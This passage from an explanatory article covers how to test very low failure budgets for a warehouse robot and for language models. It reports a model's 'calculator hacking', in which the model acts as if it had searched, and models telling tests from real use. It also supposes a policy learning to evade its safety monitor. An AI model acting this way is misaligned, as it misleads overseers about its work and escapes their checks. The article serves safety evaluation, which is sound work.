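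This works well when costs are common. With a budget of 10⁻⁶ and batches of 1,000 runs, the program almost never sees a cost. A policy exactly at its budget has a collision in only one batch in 1,000. With K = 0.01, a value that Stooke and colleagues used, the updates are:

| Collisions in the batch | Estimated cost per run | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.00000001 |
| 1 | 0.001 | +0.00001 |

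Suppose the robot finds a shortcut past a busy doorway. It gains 0.01 of reward per run but causes a collision on one run in 10,000, a hundred times the budget. The shortcut remains worthwhile until λ reaches 100, when the expected penalty, 100 × 10⁻⁴, cancels the gain. At this collision rate λ rises by about 10⁻⁶ per batch on average, so reaching 100 would take 100 million batches, or 100 billion runs, compared with 3 million runs to test the budget.

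Developers can raise K. At K = 100,000, a single collision raises λ by about 100, but the penalty then depends on when the last collision happened to occur. When Stooke and colleagues used a high K in their own tasks, the penalty swung between extremes and the policy earned less reward.

Even a large penalty can't steer a policy away from dangerous actions if the training data doesn't show which actions are dangerous. In a batch without collisions, every run has the same cost, so the data gives no evidence that the shortcut is more dangerous than the long way round. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an extreme example. A policy chooses between a safe action with no reward and an unsafe one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the budget is 0. The policy learns from a world model whose training data never included the unsafe event, so the model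 predicts the same cost for both actions. Real costs keep raising λ, but the policy still learns to choose the unsafe action, however large λ becomes.

One remedy is to spread the cost of a failure over the steps that led to it. If taking a blind corner too fast raises the chance of a collision from 0.1% to 1%, that step gets a cost of 0.009. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) proves that this can leave the total expected cost, and therefore the best policy, unchanged. Spreading the cost gives the program something to learn from at every step, but someone must first estimate how much each step adds to the risk, which normally requires examples of failures. Even long training may not produce any. Tomilin and colleagues trained each policy for 500 million steps, or 500,000 runs of 1,000 steps. A policy that caused a collision once in a million runs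 would have a 61% chance of completing that training without one.

### Choosing the best of 100 checkpoints

Training produces many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and developers want to release the best one. If they choose it by its test results, the usual 3.0/d runs are no longer enough.

Suppose developers test 100 checkpoints, all slightly over budget. Each has a 5% chance of completing 3.0/d runs without a collision, so about five should do so. If the tests are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. The developers could then release a policy that had no collisions in its test, although none of the 100 meets the budget.

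To prevent this, the chance that any of the 100 passes must be at most 5%. Each one passes n runs with probability e^(−nd), so it is enough that

100 × e^(−nd) ≤ 0.05,

which gives n = ln(2,000)/d, or 7.6/d. This holds even if all the checkpoints face the same test scenarios. In general, k candidates need ln(20k)/d runs each:

| Checkpoints compared | Runs needed for each | With d = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
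| 1 | 3.0/d | 3.0 million |
| 10 | 5.3/d | 5.3 million |
| 100 | 7.6/d | 7.6 million |
| 1,000 | 9.9/d | 9.9 million |

Testing all 100 checkpoints this way takes 760 million runs. Developers need far fewer if they choose one checkpoint by any method they like, then test only that one on 3 million fresh runs. If it fails and they test another, they have compared two candidates and need to plan for that. The count of candidates should also include checkpoints from abandoned training runs if the developers rejected them because of their results on the same test.

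### Budgeting for a precursor

A more practical approach is to set the budget on something that happens more often and usually comes before a collision. For the warehouse robot, this precursor could be moving faster than walking pace within two metres of a person. A separate monitor with its own scanner cuts the power when this happens. If every serious collision starts with a precursor, then

P(collision) = P(precursor) × P(monitor fails, given a precursor).

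Nuclear engineers do a similar calculation when they multiply how often a reactor needs its protection system by the chance that the system fails. If precursors happen on at most one run in 10,000 and the monitor fails on at most one precursor in 1,000, the collision probability is at most

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per run.

Testing this takes 30,000 runs without a precursor and 3,000 precursors without a monitor failure. Demonstrating 10⁻⁷ directly would take 30 million runs.

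The engineers need fewer runs because they can stage the precursors by driving the robot towards a dummy 3,000 times. If they waited for 3,000 precursors to happen naturally, at one in 10,000 runs, they would need 30 million runs, as many as for the direct test.

Each test has 95% confidence, and so does the combined claim, as long as the engineers fix both limits in advance. If the true product is above 10⁻⁷, at least one factor must be above its limit, and the system has at least a 95% chance of failing that factor's test. If neither test allows any failures, the combined confidence is higher than 95%. A system with both factors at their limits has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of passing both tests, and no other pair of factors with the same product gives a better chance.

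If the engineers instead calculate a 95% bound for each factor from the results and multiply the two bounds, the 5% risks of error can add up, so they can rely on only 90% confidence in the product. They would need two 97.5% bounds for 95% confidence.

The precursor test should probably allow some failures. A policy with half the permitted precursor rate has a 78% chance of failing the 30,000-run test, which allows none. A test that allows ten precursors takes 170,000 runs, but the same policy has a 77% chance of passing it. Ten precursors are acceptable because, unlike collisions, they do little harm, especially on a test floor without people.

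This method has two weaknesses. Some collisions may have no precursor, such as a shelf falling on someone after the robot clips it. The full equation therefore has another term,

P(collision) = P(precursor) × P(monitor fails, given a precursor) + P(collision without a precursor),

and neither test limits it. The company needs a design argument that such collisions are rare enough, or a broader definition of the precursor.

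The staged precursors may also differ from the natural ones, and ten natural examples are too few to show the real mix. If one kind of precursor, such as a person stepping out from behind a moving trolley, makes up a tenth of the total, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten is of that kind. If the monitor misses every precursor of that kind, its failure probability is at least 0.1, not 10⁻³. The claim is stronger if the engineers can explain why the monitor should work for any kind of approach, for example because its scanner covers the area all round the robot from floor level.

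Retraining the policy can change both factors, even if nobody touches the monitor. Suppose the old policy has precursors on one run in 10,000. The monitor catches all of the ordinary ones but misses a difficult kind that makes up one in 1,000 of them. Retraining then removes nine-tenths of the ordinary precursors and none of the difficult ones:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Precursors per run | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
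| Monitor failures per precursor | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
| Collisions per run | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

If the developers measured only the new precursor rate and reused the old figure for the monitor, they would claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the true rate. Penalising the policy whenever the monitor intervenes could make matters worse, because the policy could then earn more reward by getting close to people in ways the monitor misses.

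In principle, the method could reach 10⁻¹⁰ per run by combining a monitor that fails once in 10,000 precursors with a precursor budget of 10⁻⁶. Testing the monitor would take 30,000 staged precursors, and testing the budget would take 3 million runs. But collisions without a precursor would also have to happen less than once in 10 billion runs, and the two tests provide almost no evidence of that.

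### Cost limits in current benchmarks

Research on safe learning mostly uses far looser budgets. Stooke and colleagues set cost limits between 25 and 200 per episode. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues use 25 by default and also try 15 and 35. If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, such as steps spent in a hazard zone or above a speed limit.

In CRAX, a policy counts as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below the limit. Even if none of those episodes had a catastrophic failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures would be 2.3% per episode. Frequent costs are useful for comparing training methods, which is the benchmark's purpose, but "safe" in its results table has a very different meaning from the one in an aviation standard.

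Training also tends to use up the whole budget, because getting more reward usually means accepting more cost. On the easiest version of one navigation task in these results, five of the seven safe-learning methods finished with average costs between 24.8 and 25.2. Three of them counted as safe and two as unsafe, a distinction that could easily be due to chance.

This makes it hard to demonstrate that a policy meets its budget, because a policy that only just meets the limit will almost always fail the test. Developers should therefore train to a much stricter budget than the one they plan to claim. This margin may substantially reduce reward. In CRAX, tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered reward by more than loosening it to 35 raised it.

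Some researchers set the cost limit to zero. The penalty λ can then only rise, but it still rises only after a failure. *SB-TRPO* (2025) used a zero limit for the methods it compared and reported a safety probability alongside the average cost. Its results table italicizes safety probabilities below 50%, while a collision budget of 10⁻⁶ requires 99.9999%.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers who study language models face the same shortage of failures, and some try to predict rare behaviour from smaller tests. A model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one if asked 1,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small test to predict the highest in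 a larger one.

Their method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. In an invented example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase:

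| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful to a developer who would otherwise have seen nothing wrong, but a bound with 95% confidence should be too low at most 5% of the time.

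The method also extrapolates, like the reliability growth models that predict a program's future reliability from its past bugs. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude, with test queries drawn from the same source as the later ones. They expect it to extend to billions of queries, but their experiments can't confirm that. If a failure depends on a kind of query that the small test didn't include, the ten highest scores may give no sign of it.

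Later work has made it possible to measure the individual probabilities with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered each model to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the results by importance sampling. They could estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. They also showed that sampling one answer per query can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 tries. Rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence that the risk is low for another.

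Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used the fact that failures cluster. On one type of school maths problem, about 82% of one model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. By concentrating on such inputs and reweighting the results, they needed up to 156 times fewer answers for the same precision. But they left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures, which are the cases that matter most for a very low budget.

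Other methods break a rare event into a series of more common ones and multiply their probabilities, much as a precursor rate is multiplied by a monitor's failure probability. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They kept the prompts with the longest answers, generated similar ones, and repeated the process. If each round keeps the top tenth, five rounds reach an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

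*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also multiplies conditional probabilities, and proposes a way to score the resulting estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. This suits safety work, where an estimate ten times too low is usually worse than one ten times too high.

The most direct check against real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted different kinds of misbehaviour to predict their rates after release. They then compared the predictions with what the new model did once released. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator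 while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Differences between the test environment and the real one caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This supports the earlier worry about simulators, since even replaying real conversations on the company's own systems did not remove these differences. Overall, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well as the simulation, although the simulation did better for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

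Replaying real conversations seems to make models less likely to recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The rate for simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%. Forecasts like these can help developers find problems early and decide where to test more, but they don't yet justify a smaller test for a budget for catastrophic failures.

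### What a budget report should state

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a reliability claim means little unless it specifies the users, the conditions of use and what counts as failure. In Zhao's example, a company accepts a particular version of a customer-support model only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% per billing dispute. The acceptance expires after a stated time or if the service changes too much. Supporting this modest claim takes only 119 failure-free conversations, if they are independent and represent real use.

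A report on a cost budget needs the same details, plus some that are specific to training. For the warehouse robot, it might look like this:

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Versions | Policy 41 and monitor 6, both frozen |
| Unit of exposure | One delivery run of about six minutes |
| Cost | 1 for hitting a person at more than 1 metre a second, otherwise 0, with no discounting |
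| Budget and reason | 10⁻⁷ per run, or one collision every two years for 100 robots |
| Conditions of use | Two named warehouses, dry floors, trained staff |
| Training target | Precursors on fewer than one run in 50,000 |
| Precursor test | 7 precursors in 170,000 runs, with a limit of 10 set in advance |
| Monitor test | 3,000 staged precursors with no failures, and how the engineers chose the mix |
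| Detection of failures | Ceiling cameras, which caught all 40 planted precursors |
| Simulated evidence | None counted towards the budget |
| Selection | 100 checkpoints compared, and the chosen one tested on fresh runs |
| Confidence | 95% for the product of the two limits |
| Collisions without a precursor | A design argument, with no test result |
| When the claim ends | After 12 months, or after any change to the policy, the monitor or the warehouse layout |
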